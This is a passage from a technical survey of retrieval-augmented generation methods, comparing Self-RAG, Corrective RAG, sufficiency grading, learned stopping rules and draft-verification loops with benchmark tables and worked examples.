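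That result depends on the support grade being right. If the model had given the false sentence about the heart attack a 0.90 probability of "fully supported" and 0.10 of "partially supported", it would have scored 2.275 and ranked first. In this formula, the sentence's probability rarely matters much. For a 20-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9, the first term adds only 0.12, while the grades can add up to 2.5.

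With these default settings, a bad grade lowers a sentence's score but does not exclude the sentence. In a biography of the businessman Rory Tapner, the larger 13B version wrote that he had run the bank Coutts since 2010. It then correctly graded this sentence as contradicting the passage, which said that he stepped down in 2015, but the sentence stayed in the answer. Users can instead set a hard constraint that removes any sentence with such a grade.

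### What retrieval adds and what the training adds

The original scores are dated because they come from 2023 Llama 2 models, but two comparisons in the experiments help separate the benefit of retrieval from the benefit of Self-RAG's training. The first is between plain Llama 2 7B with and without a single search. The second uses Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on the same instructions and answers as Self-RAG, but without passages or reflection tokens, and given retrieved passages only at test time. PopQA and TriviaQA scores are the percentage of responses that contain a correct answer.

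| System | PopQA | TriviaQA | Biographies (FActScore) | ASQA exact match | ASQA citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no search | 14.7 | 30.5 | 44.5 | 7.9 | – |
| Llama 2, single retrieval | 38.2 | 42.5 | 78.0 | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| Fine-tuned Llama 2, single retrieval | 48.7 | 57.3 | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 |

The biography results are the most direct evidence on factual errors. A single search cut the share of unsupported facts from 55.5% to 22.0%, and Self-RAG cut it to 18.8%, so about nine tenths of the total improvement came from giving an ordinary model passages to read.

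Even the last three points may partly reflect answer length. Self-RAG 7B scored higher on biographies than the 13B version, which got 80.2. Asai and colleagues attribute such results to the smaller model's tendency to write shorter, precisely grounded text, which FActScore rewards.

On 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects, the first search added 23.5 points, ordinary fine-tuning added 10.5, and Self-RAG's additions contributed another 6.2. Those additions contributed more on TriviaQA, at 9.1 points.

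On ASQA, Self-RAG's answers were slightly less complete than the fine-tuned model's, but its citation precision was 13 times as high. Part of this gap arises because Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage and cites that passage, while the other models were told to add citation numbers themselves, which small models did very badly. ChatGPT, given the same documents and instruction, reached a citation precision of 65.1, and its citation recall of 76.6 was higher than Self-RAG's 67.8.

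Self-RAG seems to rely on its passages more than other models. Asai and colleagues took PopQA and TriviaQA questions that each model answered correctly and looked for the answer in the retrieved text. The retrieved text lacked the answer for 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers, compared with 15% to 20% for the instruction-tuned models without reflection tokens. Correct answers with no support in the cited source (the second row of the Versus table in the opening section) should therefore be rarer with Self-RAG.

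These experiments provide little evidence about *repeated* searching. PopQA and TriviaQA offer little opportunity for a second search. For ASQA, every system used five documents that came with the test set, so Self-RAG could choose again among those five for each sentence but could not find new ones. Only the biographies were long enough for later searches to make much difference, and the three-point gain there also includes the effects of training and grading.

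### Removing one part at a time

Asai and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time, using a version trained on 50,000 examples. The scores below come from the table in the web version of their paper, *Self-Rag* (2023). PubHealth is a set of public health claims that the model must label true or false.

| Version | PopQA | PubHealth | ASQA exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 45.5 | 73.5 | 32.1 |
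| *Changes to training* | | | |
| No passages | 43.6 | 67.8 | 31.0 |
| One passage per example, no reflection tokens | 42.6 | 72.0 | 18.1 |
| *Changes when answering* | | | |
| Never search | 24.7 | 73.0 | – |
| Search only if the model's retrieve token is "yes" | 28.3 | 72.6 | – |
| Use only the top passage | 41.8 | 73.1 | 28.6 |
| Leave the support grade out of the score | 44.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 |

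On PopQA, retrieval again matters far more than grading. Removing search lowers the score by 20.8 points, while removing the support grade lowers it by 1.4. Using only the top passage, which leaves nothing to choose between, lowers it by 3.7. On PubHealth, each change at answering time moves the score by less than one point.

The model's own requests for evidence worked surprisingly badly. When the system searched only if the model output "yes", PopQA accuracy was 28.3%, close to the score with no search at all. The model must have output "no" for many questions about obscure subjects, which are the ones it should look up. GPT-4's instructions don't explain this, because they call for a search even for the capital of France. The threshold of 0.2 fixes the problem by overriding most of the model's "no" outputs. The good PopQA results therefore came from tuning the system to search nearly every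 time, rather than from the model learning when to search.

The ASQA scores come from a sample of 150 questions, so the changes of 1.5 and 3.5 points are too small to interpret. The drop to 18.1 without reflection tokens is much larger, but the version trained without any passages scored 31.0, so part of the drop may come from training on one unfiltered passage per example.

Asai and colleagues also varied the weight on the support grade. A higher weight improved citation precision on ASQA but lowered MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing. They suggest that longer, more fluent answers contain more claims that the citations don't fully support. Reducing unsupported claims may therefore require shorter answers.

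### One model grading its own work

The obvious objection to Self-RAG is that the same model writes the answer and grades it. If it misreads a passage while writing a sentence, it may misread the passage in the same way while grading. It also learned to grade from a critic model trained on GPT-4's judgments rather than people's, so it can inherit mistakes from both the critic and GPT-4.

Asai and colleagues checked this chain at three points. They compared GPT-4's labels with their own judgements on 20 examples of each token type, then measured how often the critic matched GPT-4 on examples held back from training. Finally, human annotators checked the finished model's relevance and support grades on 50 sampled outputs from PopQA and the biographies, and *Self-RAG* gives the results.

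| Token | GPT-4 matches the researchers | Critic matches GPT-4 | Model matches annotators, PopQA | Model matches annotators, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Relevant | 95% | 80.2% | 95% | 90% |
| Supported | 90% | 93.5% | 90% | 85% |
| Useful | 80% | 73.5% | – | – |

These figures are good, and the support token is more accurate than might be expected. But with only about 50 outputs, a measured 85% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from the low 70s to the low 90s. An accuracy rate also counts both kinds of mistake equally, although grading an unsupported sentence as supported, which falsely assures the reader, is worse than losing a good sentence by grading it as unsupported.

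One of the annotated examples is a mistake of the second kind. For the question "Who is the author of The Lie?", the search returned a page about *Lying*, a book-length essay by Sam Harris. The model confused the two titles and answered "Sam Harris". It made the same mistake in all three grades, rating the passage relevant, the answer fully supported and its usefulness 5 out of 5.

The check also missed sentences that never received a grade. In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the model correctly graded its first sentence "fully supported". It then output "continue" and added that he was born in Moscow and was president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. The passage contained neither claim, and the model gave neither sentence a support grade. The annotators still recorded its grades for this biography as correct, because the only support grade it gave was correct.

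This helps to explain why annotators in the same check judged only 70% of the biographies to be both plausible and supported, compared with 92.5% of the PopQA answers. Those figures exclude answers that the model had marked as irrelevant or unsupported. For long text, the gaps between grades may be a bigger problem than errors in the grades.

The instructions for GPT-4, at the start of the chain, also contain a small flaw. They reserve "fully supported" for sentences that almost repeat part of the evidence, but their worked example gives that grade to a sentence listing uses of word embeddings (numerical representations of words). The list includes text classification and synonyms, which the passage doesn't mention, so the stated rule called for "partially supported". Nobody knows how much this example affected the 11,181 labels, but it pushed GPT-4 toward overstating support.

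Asai and colleagues acknowledge that Self-RAG can still produce text its citations don't fully support. They say the grades can help readers verify an answer, which is a weaker claim than saying the model verifies itself. The next section covers the main alternative, a separate grader.

### Successors and later tests

*Open-RAG* (Islam, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), the best-known successor to Self-RAG, keeps the grades but drops the learned trigger for retrieval. It has the same four types of reflection token and used Self-RAG's critic to produce most of the labels. When given a question, the model first writes an answer without searching. The system then computes the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities, which equals *e*^(−*u*) for the uncertainty score *u* in the previous section, and searches if this mean is too low.

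On PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth, accuracy rose steadily with the geometric mean but showed no such pattern with the probability of the retrieve token. Together with the PopQA ablation, this is fairly strong evidence that Self-RAG did not learn to identify questions it can't answer without retrieval. GPT-4's labels probably could not have taught it this, because they reflect whether documents would help with a question in general, not whether Llama 2 can already answer it.

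Open-RAG also addresses multi-hop questions, which Self-RAG's training data largely lacked. Islam and colleagues added 28,000 training examples built from two-hop HotpotQA questions, with misleading passages mixed in. They also split parts of the network into eight "experts", two of which are active at a time. The results below are exact-match scores.

| System | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
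|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 7B | 40.2 | 22.1 | 24.6 |
| Open-RAG 7B | 63.3 | 41.6 | 51.5 |

Almost all of the gain came from the training data. A version of Open-RAG without the experts already beat Self-RAG by 21.7 points on HotpotQA and 17.9 on MuSiQue. Open-RAG had trained on HotpotQA questions, which inflated its lead there, so MuSiQue is the better test. A separate retriever assembled sets of passages covering all the hops, and the model read each set in one pass, so these gains did not require a retrieval loop.

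Open-RAG changes how multi-hop training examples are labeled, which makes its support token harder to interpret. An example is labeled "fully supported" if every passage in the set individually passes the critic's check, and "partially supported" otherwise. The label therefore measures the quality of the passages, not whether the answer follows from them.

Islam and colleagues also list Self-RAG 7B's biography score as 78.6, not the 81.2 originally reported. If the lower figure is right, Self-RAG had almost no advantage over plain Llama 2 with a single search, which scored 78.0 in both papers.

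Grading is harder in specialist fields. *Improving Medical Reasoning through Retrieval and Self-Reflection with Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2024) introduced Self-BioRAG, a medical version, and tested Self-RAG's original critic on biomedical text. The critic agreed with GPT-4 on whether a passage supported an answer at most about 70% of the time, compared with 93.5% on general text in the original experiments. A critic of the same size trained on biomedical examples did better, agreeing at most 76% of the time. *Learning to Retrieve and Reason on Knowledge Graph through Active Self-Reflection* (2025) adapted Self-RAG to databases of linked facts, with tokens for relevance, rationality and utility.

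In *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap*, Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff (2026) used Self-RAG as a baseline on MALT, which requires systems to complete rare facts, such as where a little-known person studied. Self-RAG 7B scored 54.2% exact match, compared with 13.6% for Llama 2 7B's chat version without retrieval. Their method reached 58.6% with the same chat model and no additional training. It searches with several phrasings of the relation, such as "alma mater" for "educated at", and has GPT-4o mini summarise the results. Some of the gain may come from using a stronger model for the summaries, but the result suggests that better queries and tidier evidence can replace much of the special training.

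*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares human judges with GPT-4o on the same three levels of support. GPT-4o is a separate judge, so the comparison can't show whether a model grades its own sentences too generously.

Evidence on self-assessment by reasoning models is mixed. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examined remarks such as "Looks good" in three models' reasoning on difficult maths and science questions. Steps the models commented on favourably were correct 78.1% of the time, compared with 66.2% for steps they seemed unsure of and 45.6% for steps they criticised. The remarks were therefore informative, but more than a fifth of the approved steps were wrong. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), prompting a model to reflect on its answers improved results on TruthfulQA but lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about 4%. Neither experiment involved trained reflection tokens,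 but the HotpotQA result gives reason not to assume that self-criticism helps with multi-hop questions, which are the main target of retrieval loops.

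## Grading passages and deciding when to stop

Self-RAG has one model write the answer and grade it. The systems in this section put a separate check between the search and the answer. Corrective RAG grades the passages from the first search. Later systems check whether everything found so far is enough to answer the question, and search again if it isn't.

### Corrective RAG

Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, trained a small evaluator to grade passages before the main model reads them. They fine-tuned T5-large, a model with 0.77 billion parameters, on PopQA questions. For each question, they used a passage from the subject's Wikipedia page as a relevant example and other search results as irrelevant ones.

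The evaluator scores about ten passages per question, one at a time, from −1 to 1. Two thresholds (0.59 and −0.99 on PopQA) then determine what the system does:

- **Correct.** At least one passage scores above the upper threshold. The system cuts the passages into strips of a few sentences, scores each strip with the same evaluator and passes on only the relevant ones.
- **Incorrect.** Every passage scores below the lower threshold. The system discards them all, has ChatGPT turn the question into keywords, and searches the web, preferring sites such as Wikipedia. It filters the web pages in the same way.
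- **Ambiguous.** In all other cases, the model receives both the filtered passages and the filtered web results.

Corrective RAG searches at most twice, and the second search does not depend on a draft answer. This makes it closer to single retrieval with a correction step than to a retrieval loop.

The scores below are from 2024 and were measured with the Llama 2 7B model that Asai and colleagues had trained for Self-RAG. ARC-Challenge is a set of multiple-choice science questions.

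| Method | PopQA | Biographies (FActScore) | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 52.8 | 59.2 | 39.0 | 53.2 |
| Corrective RAG | 59.8 | 74.1 | 75.6 | 68.6 |
| Self-RAG | 54.9 | 81.2 | 72.4 | 67.3 |
| Self-RAG with corrected passages | 61.8 | 86.2 | 74.8 | 67.2 |

Adding the correction step to Self-RAG cut the share of unsupported facts in biographies from 18.8% to 13.8%. However, the web search favours Wikipedia, so some of that gain may come from reading the source that FActScore checks against. The improvement over single retrieval is also less impressive than it looks, because plain Llama 2 7B with a single search scored 78.0 on biographies in the Self-RAG experiments, higher than Corrective RAG's 74.1.

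Yan and colleagues also tested how much of the gain came from the extra web pages. The scores are for PopQA.

| Version | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B trained for Self-RAG |
|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 50.5 | 52.8 |
| Single retrieval plus web results for every question | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| Corrective RAG | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| Corrective RAG without filtering the passages into strips | 49.8 | 54.2 |

Web results alone added one or two points. Without the filtering, most or all of the gain disappeared. Removing any one of the three actions lowered the score by only 0.3 to 1.7 points. The evaluator therefore seems to help mainly by cutting irrelevant sentences, and much less by deciding when to search the web.

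*Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Yalavarthi, 2026) reports a similar result with a different model. With the original evaluator and no second search, the system scored 54.4% on PopQA, compared with 51.4% for single retrieval. Adding a Wikipedia search lowered the score to 53.2%. The single-retrieval baseline read only the top passage, so part of the three-point gain may come from reading more of the results.

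Yalavarthi also examined which words most affected the evaluator's scores. In nine examples, the main factor was whether names in the question also appeared in the passage. Such an evaluator can approve a passage that is on topic but lacks the answer. For PopQA's 40 questions about someone's religion, the evaluator's most common grade was "correct", but the model answered only 5% of them correctly. Yan and colleagues measured the evaluator's accuracy at 84.3%, compared with at most 64.7% for ChatGPT, but they used PopQA, which contains the kind of question the evaluator was built for.

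### Relevant passages and sufficient evidence

On the Versus question, the page about the fashion label would probably get a high score because the question names the label. One high score is enough for the grade "correct", so Corrective RAG would not search again. The model would then have the founder's name but nothing on how he died. Self-RAG's relevance token has the same limitation, since it also grades one passage at a time.

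In *Sufficient Context*, a Google study, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed grading the whole set of passages instead. A set is sufficient if it contains enough information to give a plausible answer to the question. The reader may combine facts from several passages but may not assume a connection that none of them states.

| Passages | Relevant? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| The page on Versus | Yes | No |
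| A biography of Gianni Versace that never mentions Versus | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes |
| The page on Versus and a page that wrongly says Gianni Versace had a heart attack | Yes | Yes |

Sufficient evidence can still be false, as the last row shows. The definition is deliberately written to allow this, because a working system has to judge its evidence without knowing the right answer.

Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched human labels of whether the passages were sufficient in 93% of 115 difficult cases. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer matched the labels in 81% of cases, but a live system could not run that check because it has no reference answer.

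### What models do with incomplete evidence

For the same 115 cases, Joren and colleagues recorded whether each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or declined to answer. The passages were sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Correct, insufficient | Declined, insufficient | Wrong, insufficient | Wrong, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 14.3% |
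| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 3.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 12.7% |

These models, all from 2024, declined more often than they answered wrongly, but most still gave a wrong answer to between a fifth and two fifths of the questions they lacked evidence for. On larger samples from standard test sets, models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially on multi-hop questions.

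In one comparison, retrieval made models less likely to decline questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of that drop is desirable, since passages make more questions answerable. Joren and colleagues suspect that the presence of text also raises a model's confidence, whether or not it helps answer the question.

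Refusing to answer whenever the evidence is insufficient would be too strict, because the stronger models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly on the standard test sets, mostly from memory. When the researchers used both the sufficiency label and the model's own confidence to decide which answers to withhold, the share of correct answers among those given rose by 2% to 10%.

Training Mistral 7B to decline questions was less successful. A fifth of the answers in its fine-tuning data read "I don't know", all for questions with insufficient passages. After fine-tuning, the model declined 2.2% of MuSiQue questions, down from 11.8%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

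A system can also search again when the evidence is insufficient. Joren and colleagues mention this use of their grader but did not test it. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a later product that does this for multi-hop questions about business data.

### Three ways to decide whether to continue

Three systems from 2025 and 2026 make this decision after each round of searching.

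| System | What the check reads | When the system searches again | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| S2G-RAG | The question and sentences selected from earlier results | When the check finds a missing fact | 4 |
| FAIR-RAG | The question and all passages kept so far | When any item on a list of needed evidence is unconfirmed | 3 |
| Stop-RAG | The question and all passages retrieved so far | Unless stopping has a high enough predicted advantage | 10 |

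To show that a stopping rule works, an experiment should compare it with a fixed number of retrieval rounds and keep everything else the same. Only the Stop-RAG experiments do this properly.

In *S2G-RAG*, Li, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model to judge whether the evidence is sufficient, using about 2,500 examples that GPT-4o-mini had labelled. If the evidence is insufficient, the judge writes a short record of what is missing. On the Versus question, the record might name Gianni Versace as the target and "cause of death" as the missing attribute. The system adds those words to the user's question and searches again. A second model then picks useful sentences from the results by number, so it can't alter their wording.

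With Llama 3 8B writing the answers, S2G-RAG reached an exact match score of 43.3 on HotpotQA, compared with 27.5 without the judge. Removing the judge takes away both the stopping decision and the targeted queries, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Li and colleagues do not report a version that keeps the targeted queries and always runs four rounds.

*FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes a system in which a language model splits the question into a checklist of required findings and marks each one as confirmed or missing. For the Versus question, the checklist would contain the founder's name and the cause of death. The missing findings become the next queries. The system uses only prompts and needs no training.

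Aghajani Asl and colleagues deliberately did not test FAIR-RAG with a fixed number of rounds in place of its checklist. They argue that such a system would no longer be FAIR-RAG and would resemble ITER-RETGEN, which FAIR-RAG had already outperformed on HotpotQA, with an F1 of 44.7 against 37.0. That argument is weak because FAIR-RAG scored 39.8 even when limited to one round. A single round involves no decision about when to stop, so part of FAIR-RAG's lead must come from something else, such as how it splits the question or filters passages.

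**Stop-RAG** learns what another round is worth. Park, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Stop-RAG*, ran a retrieval loop for ten rounds on each training question and had the model write eight answers after every round. The value of stopping at round *t* is the average F1 of those answers, and the value of continuing is the best average that any later round reaches:

$$V_{\text{stop}}(t) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \text{F1}\big(\hat{a}_t^{(i)},\, a\big) \qquad\qquad V_{\text{cont}}(t) = \max_{t < k \le 10} V_{\text{stop}}(k)$$

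Here *a* is the reference answer and *â_t^{(i)}* is the *i*-th answer after round *t*. Suppose the average F1 is 0.4 after round three, 0.9 after round four and no higher than 0.6 after that. At round three, stopping is worth 0.4 and continuing is worth 0.9, so the system should search again. At round four, it should stop, because stopping is worth 0.9 and continuing is worth at most 0.6.

A small network learns to predict the value of stopping and the value of continuing, based on the question and the passages. The final version makes the training targets less noisy by blending them with the network's own predictions for later rounds. In use, the system stops when the predicted value of stopping exceeds that of continuing by more than a tuned margin.

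Park and colleagues kept the retriever, the prompts and the model (Llama 3.1 8B) the same and changed only the stopping rule. The table gives token F1, with the average number of rounds in brackets where they reported it.

| Test set | Always ten rounds | Model prompted to decide | Stop-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 44.8 (10.0) | 44.6 (7.6) | 47.0 (8.6) |
| HotpotQA | 65.0 | 65.2 | 66.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 73.1 (10.0) | 73.3 (5.0) | 75.7 (5.1) |

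The learned rule gained one to three points over ten rounds. When the model was prompted to decide when to stop, it ran fewer searches, but accuracy barely changed. Stop-RAG's gains were smaller when Park and colleagues added it to CoRAG, a loop with a specially trained model. F1 rose by 1.1 points on MuSiQue and 0.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA, and fell by 0.1 on HotpotQA. Park and colleagues suggest that CoRAG's training had already made its model less sensitive to irrelevant passages.

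Looking ahead also seems to matter. A version that learned only a yes-or-no label for stopping scored 43.7 on MuSiQue, lower than always running ten rounds.

### How much each extra round adds

Aghajani Asl and colleagues ran FAIR-RAG with a limit of one to four rounds on 1,000 questions from each test set. The scores are the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Most rounds allowed | HotpotQA | 2Wiki-MultihopQA | MuSiQue | TriviaQA | Tokens per HotpotQA question |
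|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single retrieval | 59.8 | 36.9 | 38.0 | 79.5 | – |
| 1 | 62.8 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 82.1 | 9,787 |
| 2 | 68.9 | 45.8 | 46.5 | 83.7 | 14,332 |
| 3 | 69.7 | 45.0 | 47.4 | 83.9 | 17,281 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 83.7 | 20,299 |

The second round of retrieval added four to six points on the multi-hop sets and less than two on TriviaQA. The third changed every score by less than a point. On HotpotQA, the second round took roughly 75,000 tokens for each additional correct answer, and the third took about 370,000. The jump at four rounds on 2WikiMultihopQA is hard to explain and may be partly chance, since the sampling error is about 1.5 points per score.

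S2G-RAG's F1 on HotpotQA also rose steeply over the first few rounds and then levelled off. The system took an average of 1.6 seconds per question, about four times as long as a single search.

Aghajani Asl and colleagues go further and conclude that a fourth round makes answers worse, based on a separate test in which a language model ranked the four answers to each question. The accuracy scores don't support this conclusion, because the fourth round scored as well as the third or better on all the multi-hop sets. The ranking also favoured one round on TriviaQA, even though it had the lowest accuracy of the four. Many of the answers must have been nearly identical, so the model may have been ranking answers that were equally good.

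### Stopping too early and too late

If the retrieval loop stops too early, the model has to guess the missing fact or recall it from memory. Running the loop too long uses more compute and can make the useful passages hard to find among irrelevant ones.

Stop-RAG's results on 2WikiMultihopQA show the second error. Ten rounds of retrieval found 88.3% of the passages that the questions needed, while Stop-RAG found 82.6% in about half as many rounds. But only 21.4% of the passages from ten rounds were useful, compared with 49.5% for Stop-RAG, and the model answered better with Stop-RAG's smaller set. Selecting sentences rather than full passages is another way to limit irrelevant text. When Li and colleagues gave the model full passages, S2G-RAG's exact-match score on HotpotQA fell by 3.8 points.

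S2G-RAG's judge tends towards continuing retrieval. On HotpotQA, it declared the evidence sufficient in 6.4% of cases where a needed page was missing, and insufficient in 31.6% of cases where the system had retrieved every needed page. Some of these "insufficient" verdicts may be correct, because the system can retrieve the right page but fail to select the right sentence from it.

FAIR-RAG's checklist for deciding whether it had enough evidence was less reliable on easy questions than on hard ones. It was correct 54.4% of the time on TriviaQA, compared with 83.2% on the harder MuSiQue. In a sample of 200 wrong answers, Aghajani Asl and colleagues attributed 24.5% to this check, including cases where it ended the search too soon. They attributed 32.5% to failed searches. In another 31.0%, the model had the right evidence and still answered wrongly, as often happened in the chemistry experiments.

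A correct decision to keep searching doesn't help if the loop reaches its limit and answers anyway. One HotpotQA question asks for the national historic district near a village in Philipstown, New York. S2G-RAG's judge correctly rated the evidence insufficient after every search, because none had retrieved the page on the Valhalla Highlands Historic District. When the system reached its search limit, it answered "Cold Spring Historic District", which is another district in the same town.

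These experiments count only right answers, so they can't show whether better stopping rules reduce false statements. A system could withhold an answer if its confidence is still low when its searches run out. In *AB-RAG*, Kamthan (2026) tested a loop that stops when its confidence in the answer passes a threshold or its search budget is spent. On one set of short factual questions, 57.6% of the high-confidence answers were exact matches, and none of the low-confidence ones were.

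## Checking a drafted answer against sources

The checks in the previous section happen before the model answers. Other loops let the model write first and then look for evidence for or against what it wrote. Most follow the same steps:

1. Split the draft into claims short enough to check one at a time.
2. Write a question or search query for each claim.
3. Retrieve evidence for each query.
4. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
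5. Keep, rewrite or delete the claim.

For the Versus question, the draft might be "Gianni Versace founded Versus. He died of a heart attack." The second claim leads to the query "How did Gianni Versace die?", the search returns his biography, and the model corrects the cause of death. ITER-RETGEN also searches with a finished draft, but its model then writes a new answer, whereas these methods edit the draft. Mishra and colleagues estimate that checking a complete draft roughly doubles the response time.

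### Checking each sentence before writing the next

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, check every sentence as soon as the model has written it. They give the example of an article about a baseball player:

1. The model writes that Rick Mahler, a Major League pitcher, was born in Jupiter, Florida, in 1953.
2. The model lists the key concepts in the sentence, such as "1953" and "Jupiter, Florida". The system scores each one by the probability of its least likely token.
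3. Starting with the least certain concept, the model writes a yes-or-no question ("Was Rick Mahler born in Jupiter, Florida?"), the system searches the web, and the model answers from the results.
4. At the first "no", the model repairs the sentence from the search results, here by changing the birthplace to Austin, Texas.
5. The repaired sentence goes into the article, and the model writes the next one.

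The trigger resembles FLARE's, but it applies only to key concepts, so a word like "attended" in the Biden example should rarely set off a search. The model also changes a sentence only when the evidence contradicts it, whereas FLARE rewrites the sentence after every triggered search.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) write an article on each of 150 topics and checked the first five sentences of each by hand. The method reduced the share of sentences containing a hallucination from 47.5% to 14.5%. For Vicuna 13B, the share fell from 56% to 18%, though on only ten topics.

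These are large reductions, but the baseline had no search, so they combine the benefit of searching with the benefit of checking. A test on 50 HotpotQA questions separates the two. GPT-3.5 got 50% wrong with worked examples alone, 38% after a single search and 26% with the sentence-by-sentence check. The last two figures are 19 and 13 questions, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The model caught 88% of the false concepts when it answered its own checking questions using web results, but only 46% when it answered them from memory. The repair step fixed 57.6% of the false sentences it received. It often corrected one error in a sentence and left another. In one case it turned a false sentence about a "Harry S. Kennedy" into a true one about John F. Kennedy, who was not the subject of the article.

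In Varshney and colleagues' own results, repair made about 3% of the sentences that the check had wrongly flagged false, although they write that repair does not introduce new hallucinations in such cases.

### Editing a finished text

*RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) instead edits a text that another model has already finished, changing as little of it as possible. PaLM, a large Google model, writes questions that cover every aspect of the text. For each question, the system runs a web search, takes five pages and keeps the most relevant snippet of about four sentences. PaLM then compares the answer the text implies with the one the snippet implies and, if they differ, edits the text to match the snippet. The system rejects any edit of more than 50 characters or half the original length.

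An editor could make a text perfectly attributable by replacing it with a retrieved document. Gao and colleagues therefore report two scores. Attribution is the share of sentences that human judges could trace fully to the retrieved snippets. Preservation measures how much of the original survives:

$$\text{Pres}(x, y) = I \cdot \max\left(1 - \frac{\text{Lev}(x,y)}{\text{length}(x)},\; 0\right)$$

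Here *x* is the original text, *y* is the edited text, and Lev(*x*, *y*) is the number of single-character changes between them. *I* is 1 if the judges think the edit fully preserves the original intent, and 0 otherwise. The table compares RARR with EFEC, an earlier editor, when both use the same retrieved evidence.

| Text to edit | Attribution before | EFEC: attribution / preservation | RARR: attribution / preservation |
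|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to Natural Questions | 35.4 | 48.3 / 10.4 | 43.4 / 83.1 |
| Reasoning on StrategyQA | 24.5 | 51.7 / 3.8 | 31.5 / 84.6 |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2 | 48.7 / 23.7 | 28.3 / 78.1 |

EFEC scores higher on attribution throughout, but it often does so by reducing a whole passage to one sentence. RARR preserves the text but leaves more than half of the sentences without full support, partly because it tends to keep claims for which it finds no evidence.

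Comparing answers before each edit matters a good deal. Without this step, PaLM edited after every search. In one case, a sentence said that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef, and PaLM changed the cause to ballast water. The retrieved snippet was about marine species in general and did not contradict the original sentence.

The comparison does not prevent every false correction. A draft correctly said that the television series *In the Heat of the Night* aired on NBC. The search returned a page advertising the show on MeTV, which airs reruns, and PaLM changed the network to MeTV. The edits made short answers on Natural Questions about 5% more accurate but slightly lowered accuracy on StrategyQA.

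The wording of the query can also bias the check. One draft claimed that California produces the most peaches. A search using that sentence found an article supporting it, while the neutral question "Which state produces the most peaches?" found a newer article naming South Carolina. Gao and colleagues use the case to show that a claim can be attributed to a source without being correct. The newer article may also illustrate this, since California has long grown far more peaches than South Carolina and the correction was probably false. *FVA-RAG* (2025) describes a more deliberate safeguard, which searches for evidence against the draft and revises the draft only if that evidence contradicts it strongly enough.

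### Correcting a step before later steps depend on it

RARR is particularly weak at correcting reasoning. When asked whether Homer Simpson needs two hands to count to five, a model wrote that he has five fingers and therefore needs only one hand. RARR found a source and corrected the number of fingers to four but left the conclusion unchanged, so the edited text had better attribution but was still wrong.

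If the model had corrected the first sentence before writing the second, it could have reasoned from four fingers. Similarly, if a finished draft names Donatella as the founder of Versus, changing the name to Gianni does not add the cause of his death, but correcting it immediately lets the model use the right name in its next search.

The figures from Varshney and colleagues are consistent with this. Their check caught about 86% of false sentences and the repair fixed 57.6% of those, so repairing each sentence separately should have removed about half of the errors and left roughly 25% of sentences false. The complete loop left 14.5%. The difference could come from stopping errors before they spread to later sentences, although the search results may also have helped the model write those sentences.

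They also found that a sentence was more likely to be false if an earlier one was. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that knows little about a topic will make mistakes throughout the article whether or not one mistake causes another. A better test, which the researchers did not run, would apply the same check to the same drafts after they were finished.

Some newer systems also correct reasoning as the model generates it. In *SAFE* (2026), a separate verifier compares each step of a multi-hop answer with the passages, explains any error and has the model revise the step before continuing. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tests a similar idea on reasoning problems without retrieval. A lightweight checker found a violation in 22% to 72% of wrong answers, depending on the model, and 21% to 51% of those answers became correct after feedback.

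### Asking questions without looking anything up

*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can improve its own draft by questioning it, without new evidence. The same model performs every step. In the paper's example, a user asks for politicians born in New York, and the draft includes Hillary Clinton. The model writes the question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?", answers "Chicago" from memory, and removes her from the final list.

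In the most careful version, the model answers each question in a separate prompt without the draft, because a model tends to repeat an earlier mistake when the prompt includes it. The model then compares each answer with the draft in another prompt. The table gives FActScore results for biographies written by Llama 65B.

| Version | FActScore | Facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 55.9 | 16.6 |
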